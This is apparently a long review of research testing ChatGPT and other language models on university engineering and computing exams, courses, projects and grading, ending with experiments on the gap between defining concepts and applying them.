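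Students find tracing easy because they only have to follow the steps. For a language model in 2023, writing out a well-known algorithm may have been easier than tracing it, because textbooks and websites often print the algorithm but nobody had published a trace on that particular graph. Bordt and von Luxburg warn that ChatGPT had probably seen many similar exercises and solutions in training.

The instructions may have made tracing even harder, so some of the lost points may reflect the required answer format. The prompt asked for "short, precise answers", which discourages writing out intermediate steps, and ChatGPT had to produce each drawing as typesetting code.

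### How far scores fell on harder questions

Schulze Balhorn, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical assessment of ChatGPT's answering capabilities in natural science and engineering*, wrote to 900 staff members at Delft University of Technology, and 198 of them sent in three questions each. One had to be easy for a Bachelor's student, one at Master's level, and one an open research question. ChatGPT answered all 594 questions, using the GPT-3.5 versions of December 2022 to February 2023. The staff then rated the answers to their own questions from 1 to 5.

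Scientific correctness averaged 3.76 for Bachelor's, 3.35 for Master's and 3.43 for research questions, where 3 meant partly correct and 4 mostly correct. The drop from Bachelor's to Master's level is about a tenth of the scale.

Although nobody has fully answered the research questions, ChatGPT scored slightly higher on them than on the Master's questions. The likely reason is that a list of known methods can be mostly correct and still leave the question open. Eleven participants said that ChatGPT answered the research questions by listing established facts from the literature, without interpreting them or reasoning from them. Ratings for completeness fell from 3.51 on the Bachelor's questions to 2.85 on the research questions, and the most common complaint, in 91 of 355 comments, was that an answer was superficial or lacked detail. The facial-recognition database design in He and colleagues'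 test also lacked detail.

The staff knew that ChatGPT had written the answers, and they had no student answers to compare them with. Some may have marked the answers more harshly than they would a student's, and others may have marked them generously because the fluent writing surprised them.

Borges and colleagues had far more questions at EPFL, 3,460 of them multiple-choice. Their eight prompting methods were fairly easy to use. In some, they gave the model the question alone or after a solved example. In others, they told it to work step by step, to answer as named experts in the field, or to imagine three experts discussing the problem. In two, they had it check and revise its first attempt.

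GPT-4 scored 65.8% and GPT-3.5 scored 52.2% when the most common result among the eight methods was used. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step, which any student could think to do, raised its score from 55.9% with the plain question to 65.1%, nearly as high as with all eight methods combined.

GPT-4's score rises to 85.1% if a question counts as solved when at least one of the eight methods answers it correctly. Borges and colleagues had in mind a student who can't produce the answer but can recognise it. That may be realistic for some open questions, but it is very generous for multiple choice, where eight independent random guesses among four options would include the right one about 90% of the time (1 − 0.75⁸).

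On 229 multiple-choice questions from one computing course, GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 66.8% to 52.0% when scored by majority vote. When any correct attempt counted, GPT-3.5 came out ahead, 88.2% to 85.2%. A model whose answers vary a lot has more chances to be right by accident, so the 85.1% should not be read as a measure of how much GPT-4 knew.

The teachers who wrote the questions rated some of them for difficulty. On 376 Bachelor's questions, GPT-4's accuracy was 38 points lower for those rated "very hard" than for those rated "very easy", but the difference between "easy" and "hard" was only 11.5 points. On 693 Master's questions, the difference between "medium" and "hard", the only two ratings used, was 15.75 points. Teachers' ratings of difficulty combine several things, such as the length of the working, how unfamiliar the problem is, and how many students usually fail it.

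The 207 questions labelled by Bloom's taxonomy gave a similar result. GPT-4 did better at the lower levels, such as remembering facts, than on questions that required application or analysis. The labels are unreliable, though, because the two researchers who assigned them chose the same level for only 51% of the questions, or 84% if neighbouring levels count as agreement. For example, a question about when a small operating system acquires a certain lock could test whether students remember the lecture, or whether they understand it well enough to reject the wrong options. A modest decline from the lower levels to the higher ones is believable, but these labels can't show at which level it starts.

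On 197 questions with records of student performance, GPT-4 mostly did well where students did well. The exceptions were typically mathematical derivations and long computations, on which students scored between 50% and 90% and GPT-4's answers were mostly wrong. As at Tübingen, GPT-4 could not do some work that students could do by carefully following a procedure.

### When a model grades the answers

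GPT-4's marks for the open answers at EPFL were close to those of human graders on average, but GPT-4 and the graders agreed much less on individual answers. Borges and colleagues had 28 teaching staff from 11 courses mark 3,732 answers on the same four-point scale. Averaged over the courses, GPT-4 and the staff gave the same grade less than half the time. GPT-4 rarely used the lowest grade. When the staff marked an answer "incorrect", GPT-4 usually marked it "mostly incorrect", which gave it a third of the points instead of none.

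The errors also differed by subject, which is a bigger problem for comparing types of question. The staff gave GPT-4's step-by-step answers 62% in software engineering, while GPT-4 gave them 86%. In Analysis I, a mathematics course, the staff gave 37% and GPT-4 gave 49%. Grading by GPT-4 therefore exaggerated the gap between software engineering, which relies on text and code, and analysis, which relies on derivations. The gap was 37 points by GPT-4's marks and 25 by the staff's.

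The staff noticed that when a question needed reasoning, the models sometimes wrote long answers full of relevant material without solving the problem. A lenient grader, whether human or automated, will give such answers points. Several graders compared them to the answers of students who write down everything they know in the hope of a few points.

Newer models grade better. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) tested models on the code 570 students wrote for a practical computer vision exam. Two people had marked each student's code, and their marks differed by 2.61 points out of 35 on average. GPT-5.5 differed from the average of the two marks by 2.43 points, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash by 1.64. This comparison favors the models, since the average of two graders' marks is less variable than either grader's marks alone. In a fairer test, the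 team found GPT-5.5 about as good as a human grader and Gemini 3 Flash somewhat better.

But a small change to the instructions could undo this. Habibullah and colleagues added a short passage telling the model to be harsh, to award the minimum defensible score, and never to give partial credit if the code did not run properly. GPT-5.5's average error rose to 4.43 points. Of 17 models with freely downloadable weights, 14 became useless as graders on this exam, and three gave nearly every student zero. On a second exam, where most models had scored students too high, the same passage made seven of the 17 more accurate.

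*Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) covers GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and concludes that how well they agree with human markers depends on the model, the prompt and the institution. An AI grader that works well on definitions at one university may not work on code at another, so anyone comparing the two kinds of question needs human marks for a sample of each.

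### What question banks leave out

The main advantage of a question bank is its size. With thousands of questions, a researcher can divide the results by course, difficulty or language and still have hundreds in each group. Researchers can also give every model the same questions, and another team can repeat the test later.

A drawback of question banks is that every question has to stand on its own. When several EPFL questions shared an introduction, Borges and colleagues copied it into each one so that the models could answer them separately. This keeps scoring clean, but it means that a mistake in one part can't affect the next, as it can in a project. Question banks also don't test whether a model can find an error it made an hour earlier or keep to a decision over many steps.

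Borges and colleagues left about 57% of the material they first collected out of their final question bank. They removed duplicates, questions without solutions, and questions that needed a diagram. They also left out laboratory work and projects, because these have no single correct answer that a grader can easily mark.

Even so, they recommend that universities rely more on larger class projects, partly because these would make AI less useful. Their evidence is that GPT-4 did worse at higher levels of Bloom's taxonomy, but their sample had few questions at the top levels. They never gave either model a project, so the recommendation rested on a guess, though a sensible one at the time. Their results are also consistent with GPT-4 doing rather well on projects, since many computing projects consist largely of text and code, where it was strong.

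### Newer models on university exams

These scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are out of date, and even recent papers may test older models. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures* (Gabay, Maoz and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which predates OpenAI's first reasoning model. GPT-4o got 56.7% on multiple-choice questions from Tel Aviv University, where random guessing would give 28%, and 46.7% on questions with short closed answers.

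*Superstudent intelligence in thermodynamics* (Loubet, Zittlau and colleagues, 2025) describes two rounds of engineering thermodynamics tests at a university in Kaiserslautern, Germany. The late 2024 round used textbook-style problems without diagrams. GPT-4 scored 88.6% on a simple set and 47.5% on an advanced one, and GPT-4o scored 87.1% and 55.2%. Both sets consisted of applied problems, so the gap in scores is between easy and hard applications of the same principles.

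In April 2025, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 took an exam that 90 students had taken a few days earlier. The problems were new, so they were unlikely to be in o3's training data, and they were harder than the advanced set. Some included diagrams or asked for them. Among the students, 58% failed and one got an A. o3 scored above 90% in each of three separate runs, higher than every student. It lost a few points on its drawings and made one major mistake, on the properties of a fluid with constant density. Most of the points were for analysing the problem and setting up the right equations, not for the final number, so the high score can't have come mainly from better arithmetic.

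*From Canonical to Complex* (Geißler, Bien and colleagues, 2025) reported weaker results from a smaller test that same year, with 50 undergraduate thermodynamics questions on ideal gases, reversibility and reading diagrams. The best models of the time scored 82%, short of the 95% the team considered necessary for unsupervised teaching. On questions with images, they often did no better than chance. The subject alone therefore doesn't predict the score, and neither does the level, since both tests were for undergraduates.

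The broadest recent result on computer science and engineering comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026). Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad gave four models 433 multiple-choice questions from the 2024 and 2025 exams, in Persian and in English. GPT-5, tested in October 2025 with reasoning switched on, got 79.9% right. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 78.4%, and Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each got about 71%.

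GPT-5 scored 87% on data structures and algorithms, and 85% on both databases and machine learning. In 2023, GPT-3.5 scored 33% on the database questions that Joshi and colleagues used. The two exams are different, so the figures don't measure the improvement exactly, but the doctoral questions GPT-5 answered are unlikely to be easier. GPT-5's lowest score was 67.5%, on computer networks, which had only 20 questions.

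Figures were again the clearest weakness. GPT-5 got 84.4% of the text-only questions right and 73.1% of those with a circuit, graph or other image. In electronics, where every question had a figure, it scored 72%. Across all four models, electrical engineering looked harder than computer engineering until Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad allowed for its larger number of figures. A comparison of conceptual and design questions could mislead in the same way if the design questions contained most of the diagrams.

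The researchers ran the tests through Perplexity, a search service that offers a choice of models, and left its web search on. The exams and their answer keys were public, so GPT-5 may have looked up or remembered some answers. Its score of 79.9% is therefore an upper limit on what it could work out alone, though students using it at home would normally have web access too.

GPT-5 scored similarly in English (80.6%) and Persian (79.2%), but it answered 62 of the 433 questions correctly in only one of the two languages. OpenAI has since released several stronger models, so today's ChatGPT would probably score higher on the same exam.

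## ChatGPT as a student in whole courses

Tests on whole courses can show how ChatGPT does on projects compared with exam questions, which question banks can't show because they leave out projects. Researchers give ChatGPT the quizzes, homework, exams and sometimes projects from a real class, so the subject and the teachers' standards stay roughly the same while the kind of task changes. In 2023 and 2024, ChatGPT passed many of the exams but did much worse on programming projects. Newer models have done better on exams and short programs, but the later tests left out projects.

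### Ten engineering subjects in Australia

In early 2023, nine academics from seven Australian universities ran the widest of these tests (Nikolic, Daniel and colleagues, 2023, *ChatGPT versus engineering education assessment*). They gave the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, every assessment in ten engineering subjects, from first-year physics to a postgraduate research course. They first pasted in each question as students saw it. If the answer would have failed, they reworded the prompt and tried again until it passed or they decided it never would.

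The researchers gave percentage marks where answers were clearly right or wrong, but graded essays, reports and presentations only as pass or fail. Among the subjects for which they calculated a total, ChatGPT would have passed introductory programming with 68.2%, mathematics with 58% and physics with 56.9%. It would have narrowly failed manufacturing technology, with 47%.

The team repeated the test in February and March 2024, adding GPT-4, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini. *ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, SciSpace and Wolfram versus Higher Education Assessments*, by Nikolic, Sandison and colleagues, reports that GPT-4 was much better at calculation, partly because it could use Python for the arithmetic. It scored 100% on the final mathematics exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored 65% a year earlier. In introductory programming, though, GPT-4 made almost no difference.

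| Assessment | Weight | GPT-3.5, 2023 | GPT-3.5, 2024 | GPT-4, 2024 | Copilot, 2024 | Gemini, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final exam | 55% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Weekly labs | 10% | 87% | 87% | 94% | 91% | 72% |
| Project 1 | 15% | 30% | 33% | 13% | 7% | 10% |
| Project 2 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Weighted total | | 68% | 69% | 66% | 65% | 64% |

Every tool would have passed the subject despite failing both projects, because the exam counted for more than half of the grade. The exam and the labs also tested programming, so the table mostly shows a drop from small programs to large ones. It provides little evidence about how well the tools explain a concept compared with using it.

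One of the small tasks was to write a function that reads a file of guessed objects, one per line, and counts how often each occurs. Nikolic and colleagues gave ChatGPT's answer as an example of its outstanding work on simple requests. As printed, the sample file contains "Dog" and "dog", and the expected result counts them as two dogs. ChatGPT's function doesn't convert capitals to lower case, so it would count them separately and fail on the question's own example. The capital letter may be a printing error, though, since the curly brackets in the code were also printed as round ones.

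### Programs that failed and reports that passed

One programming project asked for a program to read a CSV file (a plain-text table with values separated by commas), analyse the data and produce statistics. The brief also placed many restrictions on the program's design. Several team members tried to get a working program from the tools in 2024, and all failed.

The restrictions are a likelier cause than the CSV file, and the team partly blamed them. A brief might, for example, forbid the usual data-analysis library and fix the name of every function, so that ChatGPT's default solution would break the rules even if its statistics were right. The paper doesn't list the actual restrictions, so this remains a guess. The CSV file alone probably wasn't the obstacle, because by then GPT-4 could run its own code in ChatGPT, and Nikolic and colleagues found that it could turn experimental data into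 tables and figures ready to copy into a report.

These marks come from only two projects in one subject. GPT-4 scored 20 points lower than GPT-3.5 on Project 1, probably because of luck or the way the marking scheme treated programs that partly worked.

Written project work went better. GPT-4 passed two of the five written project tasks across the ten subjects outright: the preliminary and final reports of a group project on sustainable product design. GPT-3.5 had already passed the preliminary report in 2023. GPT-4's research on a client was borderline. It failed the other two tasks overall, a final report for an industry client and a report on a renewable energy design, although parts of them would have passed.

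The product design reports could draw largely on general knowledge, but the renewable energy report depended on simulations in specialist software, and the industry report concerned a real company's problem. ChatGPT had the same trouble with laboratory work. When the team asked GPT-3.5 for the methods section of a distillation experiment, it described a procedure with glass beads and 5 mL samples, which didn't match the equipment the students had used.

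A thin report can also earn a pass, unlike a broken program. The team graded the reports only as pass or fail, so GPT-4's two passing reports could have been anything from barely adequate to excellent.

Missing local information could also cause a tool to fail a quiz. GPT-4 usually did well on quizzes, but no tool scored above 20% on the introductory quiz for the engineering laboratory subject. Some of the questions ChatGPT got wrong in 2023 covered information that staff had given students in person at the lab induction, which ChatGPT had no access to.

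### A control-systems course in Illinois

The clearest comparison within a single course comes from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. In *The Lazy Student's Dream*, Puthumanaillam, Bretl and Ornik (2025) tested ChatGPT on a third-year aerospace course on control systems. These systems keep a machine in a desired state by measuring and correcting its errors, as an autopilot does when it holds an aircraft level. In autumn 2024, the course had about 115 pieces of work: 92 homework questions, two midterm exams, a final exam and three programming projects with written reports.

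The team wanted to know what a student could achieve with almost no effort. They pasted the questions into the free version of ChatGPT and submitted its answers, changing only the formatting. They call this version GPT-4, though free users at that time normally had GPT-4o.

They tried three ways of asking. They uploaded a screenshot of the question, typed it out in simple notation, or typed it after giving ChatGPT the relevant lecture notes. They ran each question three times, and the wording of the answers varied more than the scores did. The lecture notes gave the best results:

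| | ChatGPT with lecture notes | Class average |
|---|---|---|
| Homework | 90.38% | 91.44% |
| Exams | 89.72% | 84.81% |
| Projects | 64.34% | 80.99% |
| Whole course | 82.24% | 84.99% |

ChatGPT would have earned a B, the same grade as the average student. It did better than the class on exams but scored almost 17 points lower on projects. The students' project average may include bonus points for early submission, which ChatGPT's score excludes, so the real gap could be a little smaller.

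ChatGPT's B depends on how the course weighted its parts. The published averages are consistent with weights of 20% for homework, 50% for exams and 30% for projects. If projects had counted for 60%, and homework and exams for 20% each, ChatGPT's total would have dropped to about 75%, while the class average would have dropped only to 84%.

The course also set short coding questions as homework, so its results show how the same model did on small and large programs in the same subject. With lecture notes, ChatGPT scored 93.2% on the homework code and 58.5% on the project code. Part of this gap could come from the homework website, which marked answers right or wrong and allowed retries. But with one attempt and no notes, the scores were still 88.2% and 56.2%. This 32-point gap under the same conditions is the best evidence in these courses that GPT-4-era ChatGPT was worse at projects than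 at short applied problems.

The project code generally performed its basic functions but lost marks for integrating the parts of the system, handling errors and running efficiently. Puthumanaillam and colleagues also found that ChatGPT favoured direct, brute-force methods and, unlike good students, seldom made its controllers robust.

The reports scored 65.8%, a little better than the code. They also counted for most of the project grade, since the overall score of 64.34% fits a split of 80% for the reports and 20% for the code. The low project score therefore mainly reflects ChatGPT's technical writing, which is often considered its strength. The reports described methods and presented results fairly well but were weak on critical analysis and on justifying design choices.

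One sample shows why a design choice is harder to write about than a method. It concerned a controller for a gyroscope, based on a standard technique called the linear quadratic regulator. This technique finds the control that minimises a total cost:

J = ∫ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu) dt

Here x is a list of the system's errors, such as how far it points from its target, and u is a list of the forces or torques applied to correct them. The matrices Q and R set how heavily to penalise error and effort. Once an engineer has chosen Q and R, a computer can quickly find the best controller. Choosing them means deciding how much effort a smaller error is worth, and the engineer can't look that up in a textbook for a particular gyroscope.

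ChatGPT's sample report stated that the system settled in 2.3 seconds and overshot its target by at most 4.2%. The team marked these figures as hallucinated. ChatGPT then recommended several advanced techniques that the course did not cover. The protocol, as the team describes it, had no step for running the simulation and giving ChatGPT the results. A real student would have had to run it, so some of the weakness in the reports may come from the protocol rather than from ChatGPT's ability to interpret data.

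ChatGPT's exam score also calls for caution, because the automatically graded part of the final reused homework questions with new numbers and the written part consisted mostly of slightly altered midterm problems. ChatGPT scored 97.4% on the automatically graded part and 86.5% on the written part. Its score barely changed when the team gave it the midterm solutions before the final, which suggests that its errors weren't simply due to lacking a worked example.

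### A follow-up that reversed the order

Ornik and other staff at Illinois later tested newer models on assignments from three other courses. In *WIP*, a 2026 work-in-progress paper, Chen, Eggl and colleagues gave 24 questions to six models. Three were ChatGPT models (GPT-5-Thinking, GPT-5-Instant and GPT-4o), and the others were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

| Type of question | Course | Questions | Scores of the six models |
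|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Introductory programming | 4 | 100%, except GPT-4o at 87.5% |
| Writing code | Introductory programming | 4 | 100% |
| Algorithm design | Computational algorithms | 4 | Above 96% |
| Short conceptual analysis | Numerical methods | 12 | 86.94% to 96.67% |

Every model did slightly worse on the short conceptual questions than on the long algorithm designs, which required pseudocode and an argument that the method was correct. GPT-5-Thinking had the highest conceptual score, 96.67%, and Claude Sonnet 4 the lowest. The mistakes included faulty mathematical reasoning, incomplete or inconsistent explanations, and methods the course had not taught.

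This is the opposite of what the early tests of ChatGPT would suggest, but it is weak evidence for a general rule. A model that solved only 85% of such coding tasks would still get four out of four about half the time. Each type of question also came from a single course, so the models may have scored lower on the conceptual questions just because numerical methods is a harder subject for them. For example, a question might ask why taking smaller steps in an approximate calculation doesn't always make the answer more accurate. Answering that takes more reasoning than reciting a definition, since it involves working out that each step adds a small rounding error and that these errors eventually outweigh the benefit of smaller steps.

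The long answers were not projects either. One sample prompt was to prove that the strings of 0s and 1s with an even number of 0s form a "regular" language, meaning one that a machine with fixed, finite memory can recognise. Two states are enough, since the machine only has to switch state at every 0. This is a stock exercise that a model can answer in one go, without opening a file or running anything. The results show that length alone didn't hurt the newer models' performance, at least at this scale.

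### Diagrams in a computer engineering course

In 2023, ChatGPT could only read and write text, so diagrams were an obvious obstacle. Deshpande and Szefer (2023), in *Analyzing ChatGPT's Aptitude in an Introductory Computer Engineering Course*, tested it during a spring course at Yale. After doing their own work, students could hand in a second version made with ChatGPT to recover up to 2% of the grade for that piece of work, and about 28% of them did. The researchers also wrote a script that sent the questions to text-davinci-003, a related GPT-3.5-era model.

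| Work | Questions with no figure | Students alone | Students using ChatGPT | Script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six quizzes | 100% | 84–95% | 87–100% | 43–83% |
| Assignment 1 | 58% | 89% | 27% | 37% |
| Assignment 2 | 32% | 91% | 8% | 8% |
| Assignment 3 | 27% | 87% | 13% | 8% |
| Questions in four lab manuals | 67–100% | 100% | 60–70% | 44–56% |

The quizzes asked for short written answers on the previous week's topics, and students using ChatGPT matched or beat those working alone. ChatGPT failed badly on the homework, which mixed algebra and code with circuit diagrams and other drawings. Deshpande and Szefer attribute many of its failures to the figures.

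Their own numbers suggest that figures were only part of the problem. If every question carried equal marks and figures were the only obstacle, ChatGPT would have scored 58%, 32% and 27% on the three assignments. Students using it scored less than half that on each one. Two of the four lab manuals had no figure questions, yet ChatGPT did about as well on them as on the other two. It must also have struggled with the text questions, which included simplifying logical expressions and writing code in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. These are applied problems, while the quizzes were closer to conceptual questions, so the contrast between explaining and applying does appear in this course.

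The lab scores cover only the questions printed in the manuals. Students also had to wire up a circuit board and demonstrate that it worked, which ChatGPT could not do.

Image input has since removed much of the difficulty with ordinary questions. In the control-systems course in 2024, ChatGPT scored only one or two points lower on screenshots than on typed questions. Chen and colleagues found no consistent difference between the two formats across six models, although GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes misread equations and numbers. Neither result shows that ChatGPT can draw a good circuit diagram.

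### Whole programs and short questions in Java

At the University of Tartu in Estonia, Marina Lepp and Joosep Kaimre have twice tested chatbots on the same course in object-oriented programming, a style in which code consists of "objects" that bundle data with the operations on it. They tested ChatGPT-3.5 and Microsoft's Copilot in *How Proficient Is Generative AI in an Introductory Object-Oriented Programming Course?* (2025). They reused the questions for ChatGPT-5.2 and four other chatbots in *Revisiting the Performance of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Introductory Object-Oriented Programming Assessments* (2026).

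The course has two programming tests, in which students get 105 minutes to write a complete Java program. In one version, they write a system for renting out laptops and tablets. The final exam is mostly short questions about how Java works, plus one longer question that requires explanations. The researchers gave ChatGPT everything unchanged, in Estonian, and in the 2026 round they counted only its first answer. They tried three versions of each test and ten questions on each exam topic.

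| | ChatGPT-3.5 | ChatGPT-5.2 | Student average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First programming test | 92% | 98% | 91% |
| Second programming test | 76% | 94% | 84% |
| Final exam | 72% | 94% | 82% |

Lepp and Kaimre concluded that the chatbots were generally better at writing whole programs than at answering short conceptual questions, but this holds only weakly for ChatGPT. ChatGPT-3.5 lost two of the exam's 33 points because it couldn't take a question with a picture. Without that question, its exam score rises to 77%, level with its score on the second test. ChatGPT-5.2 did equally well on the second test and the exam. The students also scored higher on the programs than on the exam, so the exam may have been harder.

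Still, ChatGPT-5.2 made some surprising conceptual errors. All five chatbots wrongly answered that a Java interface, which lists the operations a class of objects must provide, can't contain constants. ChatGPT-5.2 also accepted code in which a method had no body and lacked the keyword that permits this. It could write a correct program with several interacting classes but incorrectly answer a question about the rules for those classes. Exam questions tend to cover unusual cases that a working program can avoid by sticking to common patterns.

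The chatbots also still had difficulty with pictures. Some exam questions required students to match a graphics program's output to the code that produced it, or code to its output. One chatbot described a black square below a red circle when the circle was at the bottom. In the 2026 round, these picture questions were the only exam questions on which any chatbot scored zero.

The marks ChatGPT-5.2 lost on the programming tests were for small requirements. It did not specify the text encoding when reading a file, and it did not make some methods private when the task implied that they should be. ChatGPT-3.5 had made the same mistakes. Neither mistake would stop the program from running in an ordinary demonstration, and a project has many more such requirements to overlook than a test does.

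The tests are longer than most exam questions, but they aren't projects. The brief lists the classes and methods that the program needs, so much of the design is already done. The course has two group projects, but Lepp and Kaimre left them out because students choose their own topics and the grading is less consistent. That was reasonable for a fair comparison, but their result doesn't show whether ChatGPT-5.2 could plan a program from a loose idea.

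### Copying, pasting and steering

A copy-and-paste test estimates the score a student could get with very little work. It is easy to repeat, and the researcher's own skill doesn't affect the score. The result is probably close to the model's best on conceptual questions, but the test may exaggerate the gap between these and programming tasks because it leaves out the usual steps of running the code, reading the error message and fixing the fault.

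This made a large difference for two programs at Tartu. One of Copilot's programs didn't compile because of a misplaced quotation mark, and one of Claude Sonnet 4.5's because it lacked an import line. The course gives zero for code that doesn't compile, so each lost all 16 points. With these errors fixed, Copilot's program would have earned 15 points and Claude's 16. Most students would have seen the error as soon as they tried to run the program, and could probably have fixed it by pasting the error message back into the chat.

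The Australian team steered ChatGPT, as a student might, and the programming projects still failed. Nikolic and colleagues had suggested splitting a project into small parts, getting ChatGPT to solve each one and joining the solutions, but added that a student who could make this work could have done the project alone. The team repeated this argument in 2024, after its own attempts had failed.

That reply is only partly convincing. Checking whether a program prints the right statistics takes less skill than writing it, and a student who could have done the project alone may still save days of work. The team also judged what students could do without watching any try. In Illinois, though, ChatGPT's code lost marks where the parts had to be joined, so a student who splits up a project still has to do some of the hardest work.

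Giving ChatGPT more information helped in some tasks and hardly at all in others. In the Illinois course, lecture notes and follow-up prompts together raised the project code score by 2.3 points and the report score by 3, far too little to catch up with the class. In the Australian product design subject, a bare request to reflect on the course's site visits produced a failing answer, while a prompt that mentioned the brewery tour, the zero-waste workshop and the guest lecturers produced one closer to a pass. In that prompt, the student had to supply the personal experience that ChatGPT lacked, but the Illinois lecture notes could not make up for a simulation that nobody had run.

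The Yale results are similar but less clear. On the quizzes, students using ChatGPT averaged 96% and the script 67%. ChatGPT uses earlier messages as context, so it correctly interpreted "bubble pushing" as a way of redrawing logic circuits, whereas the script sent each question separately and sometimes got an answer about manipulating markets. The script also cut answers off at roughly 190 words. On the three homework assignments, where ChatGPT needed the most help, the students averaged 16% and the script 18%. But these students had already handed in their real work and had little reason to spend hours improving a second version.

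None of these courses tested ChatGPT as an agent that could run and repair its own programs. The failed Australian projects date from early 2024, and a model from late 2026 might no longer score zero on them.

### Graders who know that the author is a machine

Most of the graders in these studies knew, or could easily guess, that ChatGPT had written the work. Nikolic and colleagues gave reports and essays only a pass or fail because they worried that this knowledge would bias a finer grade. Pass or fail grading limits the effect of bias on clearly good or bad work, but a small bias can still decide whether a borderline report passes. At Yale, the teaching assistant had instructions to grade ChatGPT's work like any other student's, but Deshpande and Szefer acknowledged that unconscious bias could remain.

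As with the Delft ratings, the bias could have raised or lowered the scores. It matters less for code that has to pass a test. The second Australian project would probably have received a zero whoever the grader thought had written it, but the Illinois project score is based mainly on reports, where opinions about analysis and style count for more.

Chen and colleagues dealt with this by mixing the models' conceptual answers with the students' work, so the teaching assistant graded them without knowing which were which. They did not do this for the algorithm designs, which two graduate students marked separately using a rubric. The reversed order in their results therefore comes from comparing blind marks with marks from a different process. If the graduate students marked more generously than the teaching assistant, that alone could explain a gap of a few points.

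Blind grading would be harder to arrange for projects because teachers often see drafts, watch demonstrations and ask students about their choices. Invented measurements in a report may also reveal that ChatGPT wrote it.

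## Experiments that separate stating a concept from using it

Course projects differ from quizzes in length, data and grading, as well as in how students have to use a concept. Some experiments keep the concept the same and change only the task. In these experiments, models from before 2026 were clearly better at defining a concept than at using it, although some of the gap came from extra difficulty in the tasks themselves. Related experiments suggest that new data alone does little to make a question harder, but an unfamiliar rule can make it much harder.

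### Why definitions are easy to recall

A language model gets the most practice on material that recurs in its training text. Textbook definitions appear in many wordings, so a model can learn what the wordings have in common without memorising any of them, while a particular private problem may not appear at all.

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) tested whether models answer factual questions better when the relevant facts appear more often in training. For a question such as where the poet Dante was born, they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They tested BLOOM, a freely available model. Its largest version, with 176 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were about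 10,000.

The team ran two checks to test whether rare facts are simply harder. People who could see the relevant background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents, where the models did worst. The team also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell most on the questions that originally had many such documents, which suggests that repetition itself improves recall.

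The model tested was BLOOM rather than ChatGPT, and the questions were trivia. The document counts were also rough, since only about 60% of 300 sampled documents contained anything relevant to the question. Still, a textbook definition is much like a well-known fact, so the result helps explain why ChatGPT did well on definitions, though it does less to explain why using them might be hard.

Larger models recalled more, but Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters, thousands of times as many as BLOOM had, to reach good accuracy on rare facts. Giving the model a relevant document was more promising. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports that failures on rare and specialised knowledge have persisted as models have grown.

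### Defining, classifying, generating and editing

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tests the gap most directly. In its opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then tried to write text in that scheme, but the text didn't rhyme, and GPT-4o recognised this when asked.

Mancoridis and colleagues call this failure potemkin understanding, after the sham Potemkin villages. They start by observing that people misunderstand concepts in consistent ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will both define and write haiku incorrectly, so a few questions are enough to reveal the mistake.

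Formally, an interpretation of a concept is a function f that gives 1 to every string it counts as valid, such as a correct definition or example, and 0 to every other string. Let f* be the correct interpretation and F the set of interpretations that people actually hold. A keystone is a minimal set S of strings such that

if f is in F and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

Keystone questions are a set of questions about a concept that a person can get all right only if they understand the concept. A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation of the concept matches the correct one on every keystone question but differs elsewhere. If models can fail like this, a good score on an exam written for people doesn't guarantee that a model can use what the exam covers.

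The main experiment used a correct definition as the keystone. The team asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. Each model then had to classify examples as fitting a concept or not, generate an example that met given constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. The table shows how often the models failed these tasks for concepts they had defined correctly.

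| Task | GPT-4o | All seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | about 27% wrong | about 28% wrong |
| Generate | 38% wrong | 40% wrong |
| Edit | 35% wrong | 40% wrong |

Mancoridis and colleagues published classification error rates of 53% and 55%, scaled so that random guessing would score 100%. The actual share of wrong answers is half that, but more than a quarter is still poor for concepts that the model has just defined.

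Some of the generation failures probably reflect difficult constraints. GPT-4o's rates by domain work out to 7 failures in 9 attempts for game theory and only 5 in 23 for the other two domains. One game theory prompt asked for a game with a mixed-strategy equilibrium, in which players choose at random and neither gains by changing the odds, and specified the odds for one player. Suppose Player 1 must choose the first row 30% of the time. Player 2's two options must then pay the same on average:

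0.3a + 0.7c = 0.3b + 0.7d

Player 2's payoffs are a and c from the first option, and b and d from the second. The values a = 8, b = 1, c = 1 and d = 4 work because they make both sides of the equation equal 3.1. Finding such values takes algebra that isn't in the definition. Google's Gemini 2.0 misclassified only about 18% of the game theory examples but failed all nine game theory generation tasks.

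The framework also assumes that a person who can define a concept can use it. Students often memorise definitions they can't apply, which is why Bloom's taxonomy puts remembering and applying on different levels. Mancoridis and colleagues gave examples of mistakes that they thought a person who understood the concept would not make, but they did not give people the same tasks, so it's hard to tell how much of the gap is peculiar to language models.

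They partly answered the objection by counting a model as having passed the keystone only if it classified several examples correctly as well as defining the concept. This improved later performance only modestly. But to pass the later test, the model had to answer all ten further questions correctly. A model with a 90% chance on each would pass only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), so this test could make a fairly competent model look bad.

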